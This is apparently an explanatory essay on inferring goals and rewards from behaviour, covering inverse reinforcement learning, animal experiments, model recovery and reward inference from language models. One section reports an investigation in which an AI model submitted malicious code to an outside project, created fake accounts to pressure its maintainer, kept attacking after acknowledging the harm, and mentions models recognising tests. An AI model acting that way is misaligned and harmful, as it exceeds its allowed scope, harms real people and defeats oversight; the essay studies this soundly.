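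The observer can make a similar error when the agent has different beliefs about the environment. If the agent thinks an action leads to two cells with equal probability, rewards of 1,000 in one and −1,000 in the other cancel out. An observer who puts the probabilities at 51% and 49% thinks the action is worth 20. The example of the nurse's door involves a larger error of the same kind, because she plans with one map and the observer assumes another.

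These examples depend on enormous rewards that almost cancel. With ordinary rewards, a small error usually does little harm. If the observer in the opening example had assumed a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.9, the inferred reward would have been 9.6, close to the true 10. Restricting the possible rewards can also remove the problem. The 2023 paper notes that if only one transition carries reward, a wrong discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

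### Almost the same behaviour, opposite rewards

The behavioural model might also be wrong in some unspecified way, with the real policy always within a small distance δ of the assumed one. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward is then guaranteed to be within ε of the truth if and only if rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. No behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward meets this condition, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0.

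When a Boltzmann-rational agent with a β of 1 chooses between two actions with rewards of 0.01 and 0, it picks the first action 50.25% of the time. If the rewards are swapped, it picks the first action 49.75% of the time. The two reward functions rank the actions in opposite orders, but an observer would need about 40,000 choices to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Testing predictions can't warn the observer that they have inferred the wrong reward function, because both functions predict almost the same choices.

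In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this proof concerns rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely. Requiring large rewards doesn't help by itself, since rewards of 100.01 and 100 produce the same behaviour as 0.01 and 0. One would have to require large differences between the values of actions. That assumption is reasonable for an agent whose behaviour is far from random, but riskier for one that looks nearly indifferent, since a clumsy agent with strong preferences looks the same.

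### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic one applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any record of behaviour, they construct an agent that differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, but for which the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the agent's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record, so a recorded steering angle would have a very different probability from a nearly identical one, which is unlikely in real people.

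The optimistic result puts a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of nats lost by predicting the agent's actions with the assumed model instead of the true one. If the agent takes an action 80% of the time and the assumed model gives it a probability of 70%, D is 0.026. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes. If c is 0.1, the squared error in this example is at most 0.51.

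D compares the two models at the true reward, which the observer doesn't know, so the observer can't measure D from behaviour. In the opening example, the wrong discount factor loses 2.9 nats per choice if the later reward is set to its true value of 10, and nothing if it is set to 3.09. Fitting the reward therefore removes the loss that would have revealed the wrong discount factor.

The requirement that c be greater than zero also explains why this result doesn't contradict the negative ones. Shaping a reward leaves every action's probability unchanged, so there is no curvature in that direction. The limit therefore applies only after some other assumption has removed the shaping ambiguity, and the examples with nearly equal discount factors depend on that ambiguity. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits best. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true, that the ordinary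 distance between parameters measures error poorly, and that nobody has shown when the curvature condition holds.

Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, but they found that many natural biases satisfy it. In tests on gridworlds and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. The tests used simulated biases and one derived from real people's play.

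### People who discount hyperbolically

All the standard models discount exponentially, multiplying a reward by the same factor for each step of delay. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

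Such a person's behaviour depends on how they handle the conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* person foresees that they would go home, so they never buy the membership.

An observer might know the two costs but assume exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9. If the sophisticated person goes straight home, this observer infers that the benefits of exercise are worth less than 19, when they are worth 30. The inference fits the behaviour, so the observer has no sign that the assumption is wrong. The naïve person, however, pays 1 for nothing, which is worse than going straight home under any exponential discount factor, so doing it regularly contradicts the model. An observer who didn't know the price would miss the contradiction and could conclude that the person enjoys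 buying memberships.

Even when the observer uses the correct discount function, Skalse and Abate prove that noisy versions of these three agents leave the reward too ambiguous to determine the best policy under exponential discounting. This holds in almost any environment where episodes end, unless the agent's discounting and exponential discounting agree about the first step. The ambiguity matters to a helper who wants to act on a person's preferences without copying their changes of mind, because exponential discounting is the only kind that never reverses a preference as time passes.

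### Biased people in simulation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much damage a wrong model does in less contrived cases. They simulated biased people in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each carried a reward at one of four levels, which made 64 possible reward functions. They created each bias by changing one part of the equation for long-run value. For example, an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person looks only a few steps ahead. The observer watched up to 30 steps and computed a posterior over the reward functions.

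The observer's score was minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Lower is better, and an observer with no data would score ln 64 = 4.16 nats. An observer that treated a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than that, because a wrong model can make it confident of the wrong reward. In a small gridworld, for example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see the larger one further off, and the observer concludes that the two are worth about the same.

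An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Biased people could reveal more about their rewards than rational ones when the observer modelled them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing (0.004 nats out of a possible 1.39). A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and the observer learned 0.70 nats.

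Chan and colleagues could score the observer because they knew the true rewards. With real people, the observer would have to rely on how well the model predicts actions. That might have worked in the random environments, because 64 rewards can't reproduce every possible policy, so a wrong model would often fit badly.

The opening example shows how much this restriction matters. Suppose the noisy agent sometimes has to wait two steps for the later reward and sometimes only one. It takes the 4 in 82% of choices when the wait is two steps and 27% when it is one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and a single value for the later reward finds that about 4.5 fits best, but this predicts 58% and 48%. The mismatch would be obvious after a few dozen choices. If the observer instead lets the later reward depend on the delay, values of 3.09 after two steps and 5.56 after one fit perfectly,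 leaving no mismatch to show that the assumption about the agent is wrong.

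## Changing the environment to separate a goal from a fixed response

The rat's first 20 turns at the junction fitted "seeks food" and "turns left" equally well because the food was always on the left. More trials of the same kind would not have separated these explanations. An experimenter has to put the rat in a situation where the two explanations predict different turns.

### Moving the food

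The obvious change is to move the food to the right. Suppose the experimenter does this for five trials and the rat goes right each time. "Seeks food" now has 23 correct turns and 2 errors to explain. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, it gives the whole record a probability of

23! × 2! / 26! = 1/7,800

"Turns left" has to explain 18 left turns and 7 right turns, and gives

18! × 7! / 26! = 1/12,498,200

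The Bayes factor was exactly 1 after 20 trials, and five more have raised it to about 1,600 in favour of seeking food.

But a rat that simply turns towards any food it can see would also have gone right. Modelled as a device, this rat has one unknown probability of turning towards food on the left and another for food on the right. The record then has a probability of 1/3,990 for the first 20 trials and 1/6 for the last five, or 1/23,940 in all. This favours "seeks food" by only about 3 to 1, and even that ratio depends on the priors. The food-seeker model has a single error rate, so the rat's reliability on the left is evidence about its reliability on the right, whereas the device model estimates the two separately. A device model with one error rate for both sides would give the record exactly the same probability as "seeks food".

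Running more trials with the food on the right hardly helps. After 100 such trials with ten mistakes, the odds would still be only about 5 to 1. The experimenter needs a layout in which the rat can't get the food by turning towards it. For example, the food could be on the left behind a glass wall, where the rat can see it but can reach it only through a passage that starts on the right.

| Layout | Turns left | Turns towards visible food | Seeks food |
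|---|---|---|---|
| Food on the left | Left | Left | Left |
| Food on the right | Left | Right | Right |
| Food on the left behind glass, with a way round from the right | Left | Left | Right |

If the rat goes right in five trials with the glass, "seeks food" gives all 30 trials a probability of 1/13,485 and "turns towards visible food" gives them about 1/75,000,000. The odds are now about 5,600 to 1 in favour of "seeks food". The calculation assumes that the rat knows about the passage, so the experimenter should let it explore the layout first. Otherwise a hungry rat might run straight at the glass.

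The device could still fit the rat's behaviour if its table had an extra row for food behind glass, which would lower the odds in favour of seeking food to about 11 to 1. But a new row can be filled in only after the rat's response has been observed, and until then the device gives each turn a probability of one half. "Seeks food" predicts the first turn in a new layout. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the first trial after each change, so a limited number of trials gives more evidence when spread over many layouts. Straight after the original 20 trials, ten correct turns in one new layout would give odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of seeking food, while one correct turn in each of ten new layouts would give about 300 to 1.

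### Narrowing down the reward

Changing the environment also helps identify a system's reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier research inferred rewards from a single fixed environment, and that the exceptions aimed to imitate behaviour in the environments they used rather than generalise to new tasks.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments. They assume a perfectly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. In each environment, the condition that one action is at least as good as another is a linear inequality in the rewards, so the rewards that fit the agent's policy form a region with flat sides. The true reward must lie where the regions from all the environments overlap.

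Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can impose any transition rule needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to determine the reward up to scale and a constant shift. Trying more environments cannot determine the scale or the shift, which they regard as a mere choice of units.

A simple design shows why so few environments can be enough. The observer already knows which states the agent likes most and least, and sets their rewards at 1 and 0. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The agent stays if the state's reward is above p and gambles if it is below. The observer then sets a new p for each state, at the midpoint of the range where its reward could still lie, and runs the experiment again. Each environment tests all the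 states at once, so ten environments determine every reward to within about a thousandth.

Few experimenters have that much freedom. Amin and Singh prove that an observer limited to a fixed list of environments can do nearly as well as possible by always choosing the one expected to reveal the most about the reward function.

Even across many environments, a perfectly optimal agent with a constant reward could act as if it had a goal. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to give the right answer only when the true reward is not constant. An observer can use the method to identify which goal a system has, assuming it has one.

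A soft-optimal agent gives away more in each environment, and two environments can be enough. The cart in the corridor shows how. For each cell and action, its reward equals

log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (the value of the next cell)

where V is the soft value, which the observer doesn't know. There are three unknown values in the original corridor and three more in the version with the left and right controls swapped. The reward is the same in both, so the two versions of the formula must agree for all six combinations of cell and action. Solving these six equations leaves only one number free, which adds the same constant to every reward. An observer who watched the cart in both corridors would find the charging point. The anchored reward, which paid the cart for pressing right, fitted the original corridor perfectly but can't fit both.

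Cao and colleagues studied this approach, and Rolland and colleagues gave a general test for whether two environments are enough. The test requires the equations to determine all but one of the 2n unknown values, where n is the number of states.

### Environments that are too similar

Passing that test is not enough in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, where the agent gets a reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on which state it goes to next. In the second, they have almost no effect, but one action in state 0 makes the agent slightly more likely to stay there.

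Suppose the action raises the probability of staying by 0.01, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that likes state 1 then takes the action 49.8% of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward takes it 50.2% of the time. The two environments pass the test, since knowing both policies exactly would reveal the reward. But an observer would need about 50,000 choices in state 0 to tell the agents apart with reasonable confidence. Confusing them would matter in a third environment, where the agent can decide whether to leave state 1. There, the agent that likes state 1 leaves it on 34% of its visits, and the other agent leaves on 64%.

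Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are. In each one, the rewards that explain the behaviour form a flat sheet, and the true reward lies where the two sheets cross. If the sheets are nearly parallel, a small error in the position of either one moves the crossing a long way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a limit on how much an agent trained on the inferred reward can lose in any new environment. The limit is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the relevant angle between the sheets, so halving a small angle makes the limit about four times as large.

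They tested this in a gridworld with two demonstrators, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. As stronger winds made the two environments more different, the inferred reward worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before. The proved limit is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and a weight of 1 on randomness, one of its factors is e^20, or nearly 500 million.

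Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward inferred from one environment works approximately in any environment that is similar enough. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a tiny change can make the inferred reward useless, because that theorem relies on rewards of unlimited size, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how far apart the candidate rewards can be.

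### Agents as systems that would adapt

Interventions can also help define an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems whose policy would change if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for blocking the flow, but it is not an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

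0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter makes the floor so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, these two numbers swap. A mouse that wants cheese should switch to choosing left, once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice. A mouse with a habit of choosing right would carry on.

Further experiments can show the mouse's goal. The mouse responds to the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets cheese. If the experimenter delivered the cheese regardless of where the mouse was, it should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues turn this test into an algorithm. Roughly, a variable is a goal if the system still adapts to changes in what determines that variable, even after the experimenter has stopped the variable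 from affecting anything else.

By this definition, moving the rat's food was a weak test. A rat that turns towards visible food will turn a different way when the food moves, but it is still following the same rule. The glass wall changes where a turn leads, so it tests whether the rat would change its rule.

Still, one could describe a rat that plans its way round the glass as following a single fixed rule, which maps every layout it might see to a turn. The rat then counts as adapting its policy, rather than responding to a new input, only if the observer treats the layout as part of how the world works and not as something the rat sees. A reader commenting on an online summary of *Discovering Agents* objects that nothing clearly separates these two kinds of variable. The summary itself says that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the observer chooses.

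Kenton and colleagues criticise Orseau and colleagues' method for considering only what a system actually does, which could lead it to classify the rock as an agent. The criticism is fair when the record comes from one environment. But the same kind of comparison produced the Bayes factors for the rat, which did separate the hypotheses once the record included a change of layout.

The two approaches differ more on systems that have stopped learning. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They treat reinforcement learning the same way, since training would have produced a different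 policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally won't adapt. The trained Go network is one of the clearest agents for Orseau and colleagues, but it would presumably not be one by itself under this definition.

### Making the food worthless

*Outcome devaluation*, a standard test in psychology, changes the value of the food instead of its position. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the procedure. An animal learns to press two levers, which deliver pellets of different flavours. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes one flavour unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. The animal then gets the levers back, but neither delivers pellets.

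If the animal presses a lever because it expects a particular pellet, it should now prefer the lever for the other flavour. If it presses out of habit, because pressing has been rewarded before, it should treat the levers alike, since nothing has happened at either lever to change the habit. The experimenter withholds the pellets during the test so that the animal can't learn that one lever now leads to something unpleasant. Using two levers controls for a general loss of appetite, which would reduce pressing on both.

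In such experiments, animals perform a newly learned action less after its outcome is devalued, but extensive training under the right conditions can remove this effect. An animal can therefore press a lever to get food at first and later press it out of habit. A record of its ordinary lever-pressing might not show when this change happened.

Devaluation also partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward can explain any policy. It shows how an animal acts under two rewards, whereas the student with the alarm clock was seen acting under only one. The experimenter also knows which way the reward changed, assuming that animals like a food less after it has made them ill, which few people would dispute.

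### The two-step task

Daw and colleagues developed the *two-step task* to look for the same distinction in a long series of choices. On each trial, a person first chooses action A or B. A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b 30% of the time, and these probabilities are reversed for B. In either state, the person then makes a second choice. Each option's chance of reward drifts between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

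The informative trials have an unusual transition. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in state b, which usually follows B, and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed A. A planning agent becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to b, where it won.

Akam and colleagues simulated a habit learner and a planning agent and found almost no difference in reward. With the best settings for each, the habit learner won on 55.8% of trials and the planning agent on 55.7%. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found the same over a wide range of learning rates and noise levels. When they redesigned the task so that planning earned more reward, people planned more without being told to. Someone who doesn't plan in the original task may therefore be able to plan but not find it worth the effort.

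Akam and colleagues also simulated a reduced task better suited to animals. Each first choice leads to its usual state 80% of the time, and there is no second choice. One state pays off on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap from time to time. The habit learner won on 59.4% of trials and the planning agent on 64.9%. An agent that always knew which state was better would win on 68%.

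The bigger payoff also made it worthwhile to use a strategy that only looks like planning. Its rule depends only on the last trial: after a reward in a, choose A; after a reward in b, choose B; after no reward in a, choose B; after no reward in b, choose A. Here is which action each strategy favours on the next trial, after a choice of A:

| What happened | Habit learner | Planning agent | Fixed rule |
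|---|---|---|---|
| Went to a, reward | A | A | A |
| Went to a, no reward | B | B | B |
| Went to b, reward | A | B | B |
| Went to b, no reward | B | A | A |

The fixed rule makes the same choice as the planning agent in every row, without predicting where an action leads. Between swaps, it makes the better choice 80% of the time, so it wins on about 61% of trials, more than the habit learner does. Akam and colleagues show that a simulated habit learner can acquire this rule if it treats the last trial's result as a cue, much as an animal learns to respond to a light. Well-trained animals might plausibly do the same.

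This fixed rule can be distinguished from the planning agent by looking at earlier trials, because the rule depends only on the last trial, while the planning agent's choices depend on several, with the influence of older trials fading gradually. But this check does not rule out another simulated agent, which uses Bayes' rule to estimate which state currently yields more reward and then always takes the action it associates with that state. It was rewarded about as often as the planning agent and produced a very similar pattern over past trials. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two only by fitting both models to the choices and comparing likelihoods.

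A more direct test would reverse the transitions, so that A usually leads to b. A planning agent that knew about the reversal would switch actions immediately. The other two would keep using their old associations until experience changed them.

In the reduced task, even the ordinary habit learner can look like a planning agent if the researcher only counts how often it repeats its last choice. Once it has learned which action is better, it tends to repeat that action. The better action also leads more often to a reward after a usual transition, or to no reward after an unusual one, and a planning agent repeats its choice after these same events. Accounting for whether each choice was the better one removed the false sign of planning.

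Planning can also look like habit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) examines an argument by Dezfouli and Balleine about people who plan a whole sequence, such as "left, then left", and carry it out whatever they see on the way. If the sequence wins after an unusual transition, they repeat it, as a habit learner would. Every win ends on the same picture of money, so a person can learn that the sequence won without noticing the route.

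Morris and Cushman replaced the wins and losses with payoffs from −5 to 5, which encouraged people to keep track of where each payoff came from. With this change, planning in sequences no longer looked like habit in their simulations. Real participants still showed the pattern of a habit learner and also showed clear signs of using planned sequences, so people apparently do both.

### A coin at the end of the level

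CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported on an AI agent they had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

During training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predicted the same moves. Moving the coin showed that the reward used in training poorly predicted what the agent would do elsewhere. But it didn't show whether the agent was heading for the end or had just learned to keep running right and jump over obstacles. A level that ended on the left could help distinguish these explanations, as the glass wall did for the rat.

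### Changing what a model knows

Experimenters can change a language model agent's environment too, as well as the information it works from. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) did this to investigate an incident in its own cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

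The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", so one explanation was that it had mistaken them for part of the exercise and would have avoided harming real people. Another was that the prospect of harming someone had little influence on what it did. Both explanations fit the original record.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from it. The team made up to 16 edits to this summary, adding that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the outside world, or asked it about the maintainer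 and what the task allowed.

With about four edits, the model began to answer more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. If it attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for a simulation, the attacks should have become rarer as its answers changed.

When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 samples, although information about the harm had not usually stopped it. This is evidence that the model was not just carrying out a fixed plan regardless of what the summary contained.

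Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let it finish the task, and that its safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence about causes is relatively indirect. The direct question may also have made the model consider something it would otherwise have overlooked. Across the models they tested, only 11 to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. One could test this possibility by asking the question partway through the task and then letting the model continue.

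Replays like these are harder to interpret if a model recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it so often recognised the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that this could be an alignment test, so it might act differently when it doesn't suspect one.

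## Checking the method on systems whose objective is known

To measure how often a method reaches the right answer, researchers need to test it on systems whose objective they already know. Nobody knows for certain what a rat or Mythos 5 is pursuing, so neither can be used for this. Simulations are the easiest suitable systems to get.

### Model recovery

The standard procedure is *model recovery*, which Wilson and Collins recommend for every model comparison. The researcher simulates many records from each candidate model, fits every candidate to every record, and counts how often each one wins. Suppose the candidates are a class of goal-seeking models and a class of fixed-response models, and 100 simulated systems of each kind give these verdicts:

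| Simulated systems | Verdict "goal-seeking" | Verdict "fixed response" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 goal-seeking | 90 | 10 |
| 100 fixed-response | 20 | 80 |

The first row means that the method recognises 90% of goal-seekers. Someone holding a "goal-seeking" verdict wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be right. Bayes' rule turns the table round. If both kinds of system are equally common, the probability is

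0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

If only one system in ten seeks a goal, it is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.33

In the second case, 10 of the 100 systems are goal-seekers and 90 are fixed-response systems. The method correctly classifies 9 of the goal-seekers but misclassifies 18 of the fixed-response systems. Two thirds of its "goal-seeking" classifications are therefore wrong, while about 99% of its "fixed response" classifications are right.

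The two ways of reading the table can give very different results. Wilson and Collins simulated five kinds of player choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The simplest kind chooses at random. The most complex learns from rewards and also tends to repeat its choices. The method correctly identified every random player but only 30% of the complex ones. Yet when it selected the complex model, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 54% when it selected the random model.

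The scoring rule explains much of this. Wilson and Collins used the Bayesian information criterion, a rough substitute for the marginal likelihood:

BIC = −2 × (log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameters) + (number of parameters) × ln(number of choices)

The method selects the model with the lowest score. The complex model has three more parameters than the random one, so to score lower it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1.5 × ln 1,000 = 10.4 nats. Many of the simulated players were so noisy that no model could raise it that much, so the method selected the random model. When Wilson and Collins simulated less noisy players, the models became much easier to tell apart. They therefore advise simulating with parameter values like those that fit the real data.

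A count of verdicts also leaves out how strong each one was. If the simulated systems are drawn from the same priors as the comparison uses, a Bayes factor of 1,000 or more in favour of the wrong class should turn up, on average, in at most one record in 1,000, because the Bayes factor for the wrong class averages 1 over data from the right one. A higher error rate suggests a mistake in the code or simulated systems that the priors describe badly. Six hand-picked paths, as in the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues, are too few to check this.

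Researchers can use recovery to test an experiment before running it. When the food is always on the left, the method distinguishes food-seekers from left-turners no better than chance. Suppose each kind of rat makes its favoured turn 90% of the time, and the experimenter adds five trials with the food on the right to the original 20. The Bayes factor then favours the true description in about 99% of simulations.

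### When the true model is missing

That 99% is reassuring only if every rat is one of the two kinds. A rat that turns towards any food it can see would be classified as "seeks food" just as often, and a recovery table with two rows would not show the error. Wilson and Collins describe this as an obvious but rarely discussed problem with model comparison, which can only find the best of the models being compared. They think the models proposed for human behaviour are unlikely ever to include the true one.

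A model can fit behaviour well and still be wrong. In another simulation by Wilson and Collins, a learner has to find out which of three actions goes with each of three pictures. One kind of learner sees the pictures and the other is blind to them. The model that uses the pictures gave higher probabilities to the blind learner's choices than to the choices of the learner it correctly describes, because the blind learner happened to be less noisy. The error became visible only when Wilson and Collins ran the fitted model on its own and it learned the task better than the blind learner had.

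One partial remedy is to simulate systems that are deliberately not among the candidates and check how the method classifies them. The driver who didn't know about the short cut would be a useful test case, since a method that assumes the driver has a correct map classifies that driver as a device. But the researcher still has to think of each system to test.

To check whether a method can identify a system's reward, researchers can give agents known rewards and see whether the method finds them. Shah et al. and Chan et al. did this with simulated people whose behaviour followed equations the researchers had written. A trained neural network is a harder test because it need not follow any of the standard behavioural models.

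### Rewards inferred from language models

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. A second network scores the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers who choose the scoring network know the reward used in training, but the model may have learned to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did. A mismatch between the inferred reward and the training reward could therefore come from either the inference or the training.

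In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) began with a toy task in which Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, supplied an adjective to complete short sentences about a person. They trained it with a reward of 0.5 for a pleasant adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one, plus random noise of up to 0.2 either way. Before training, 151 of 500 completions were toxic, and afterwards none were.

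The reward was inferred from toxic completions that the model produced before the training and pleasant ones that it produced afterwards. The inferred reward is a score fitted to rate the pleasant completions higher than the toxic ones by a margin. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a text inside the model.

This score had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.75 when used to sort 250 toxic and 250 pleasant completions, so it sorted about 80% of them correctly. Its rank correlation with the true reward, measured by Kendall's tau, was only 0.40. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the score and the true reward agreed on the order of 70% of pairs.

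This result is less bad than it looks, because half of all pairs consist of two toxic or two pleasant completions. Within those pairs, the true rewards differ mostly by noise, which no method could predict. Even a method that perfectly separated toxic from pleasant completions would therefore get a tau of only about 0.5.

Most rewards take more than two values, and an inferred reward can then classify replies well but still rank models wrongly. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a polite reply, 0.8 for a curt one and 0 for an abusive one, and an observer infers 1, 0.2 and 0. Both rewards separate abuse from everything else and rank the three replies in the same order. A model that is always curt averages 0.8 under the true reward but 0.2 under the inferred one. A model that is polite half the time and abusive half the time averages 0.5 under both. Training on the inferred reward would therefore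 favour the model that is abusive half the time.

In their main experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters and a toxicity classifier as the true reward. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy. Both figures were slightly higher than the true reward's accuracy, whereas a faithful copy of that reward would have repeated its mistakes. In an appendix, the smaller model's reward scores much lower on the test set, where it caught only half of the toxic sentences. The fitting also used 1,500 sentences already labelled toxic or non-toxic as stand-ins for perfect demonstrations, so some of the accuracy may come from the labels and not from anything the language models had learned.

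The fitting produced a new reward on each of its 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but gave very different numbers, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because it could reflect the diversity of human preferences. But all eight came from one run on the same data, so their differences are better evidence that the data did not determine the reward.

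Joselowitz and colleagues also trained fresh copies of the models on the inferred rewards. In the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% when trained on the true reward. In the larger model, it fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%, but the true reward had done no better. When the original training had failed to change the smaller model's behaviour, the inferred reward classified at chance, which suggests that the method doesn't find a reward in everything. They did not fit a competing description of the behaviour that had no reward.

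### Does a narrow posterior mean that the reward is known?

The eight rewards show why one might want a probability for each candidate reward instead of a single answer. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, adapt Bayesian IRL to language models for this purpose. They treat a prompt as the state and a whole reply as a single action, which leaves little room for potential shaping. For each prompt, they take one reply from the model trained against toxicity and one from the original model. The likelihood is

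P(the trained model's reply is the preferred one) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (its reward − the other's reward)))

where α is a constant. With α = 1, a reply whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time. The reward is again a weighted sum of internal features, and the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero.

Bou and colleagues add the data in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the posterior's width by its log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the log-determinant was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after five rounds. They take this as evidence that ambiguity about the reward had shrunk dramatically.

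A fall of 701 corresponds to a volume smaller by a factor of about 10^152. But this model represents text with 2,048 numbers, and if each has its own weight, the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16%. The fit also hardly changed. The single-round reward ordered 76.0% of pairs correctly, and the five-round reward 75.2%. In exact Bayesian inference, splitting the data into rounds does not change the final posterior, so either the single-round fit used fewer pairs or the extra narrowing came from the approximation method.

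That method treats the weights as independent, which can produce a narrow posterior around a wrong answer. Suppose rude words and exclamation marks always appear together in the data. The true weights are −2 for rude words and 0 for exclamation marks, but the data determine only their sum, −2. With a prior standard deviation of 1 for each weight, the exact posterior centres both on about −1, and the standard deviation of each never falls below about 0.7, however much data we collect.

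An approximation with independent weights cannot represent certainty about the sum of two weights alongside uncertainty about how that sum is divided between them. If the data fix the sum to within about 0.1, the approximation gives both weights as −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten standard deviations from the truth. The log-determinant then falls as data accumulate, although the ambiguity remains. A narrow posterior can therefore reflect the prior, the features and the approximation as much as the evidence. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is restrictive and that weak features can make the reward harder to identify.

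They test for such shortcuts by inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts, and find that the uncertainty about the reward rises. A randomly chosen marked reply had a more uncertain reward than a randomly chosen clean one 86 to 88% of the time. A toxicity score alone distinguished such pairs only 55 to 58% of the time, where 50% is chance.

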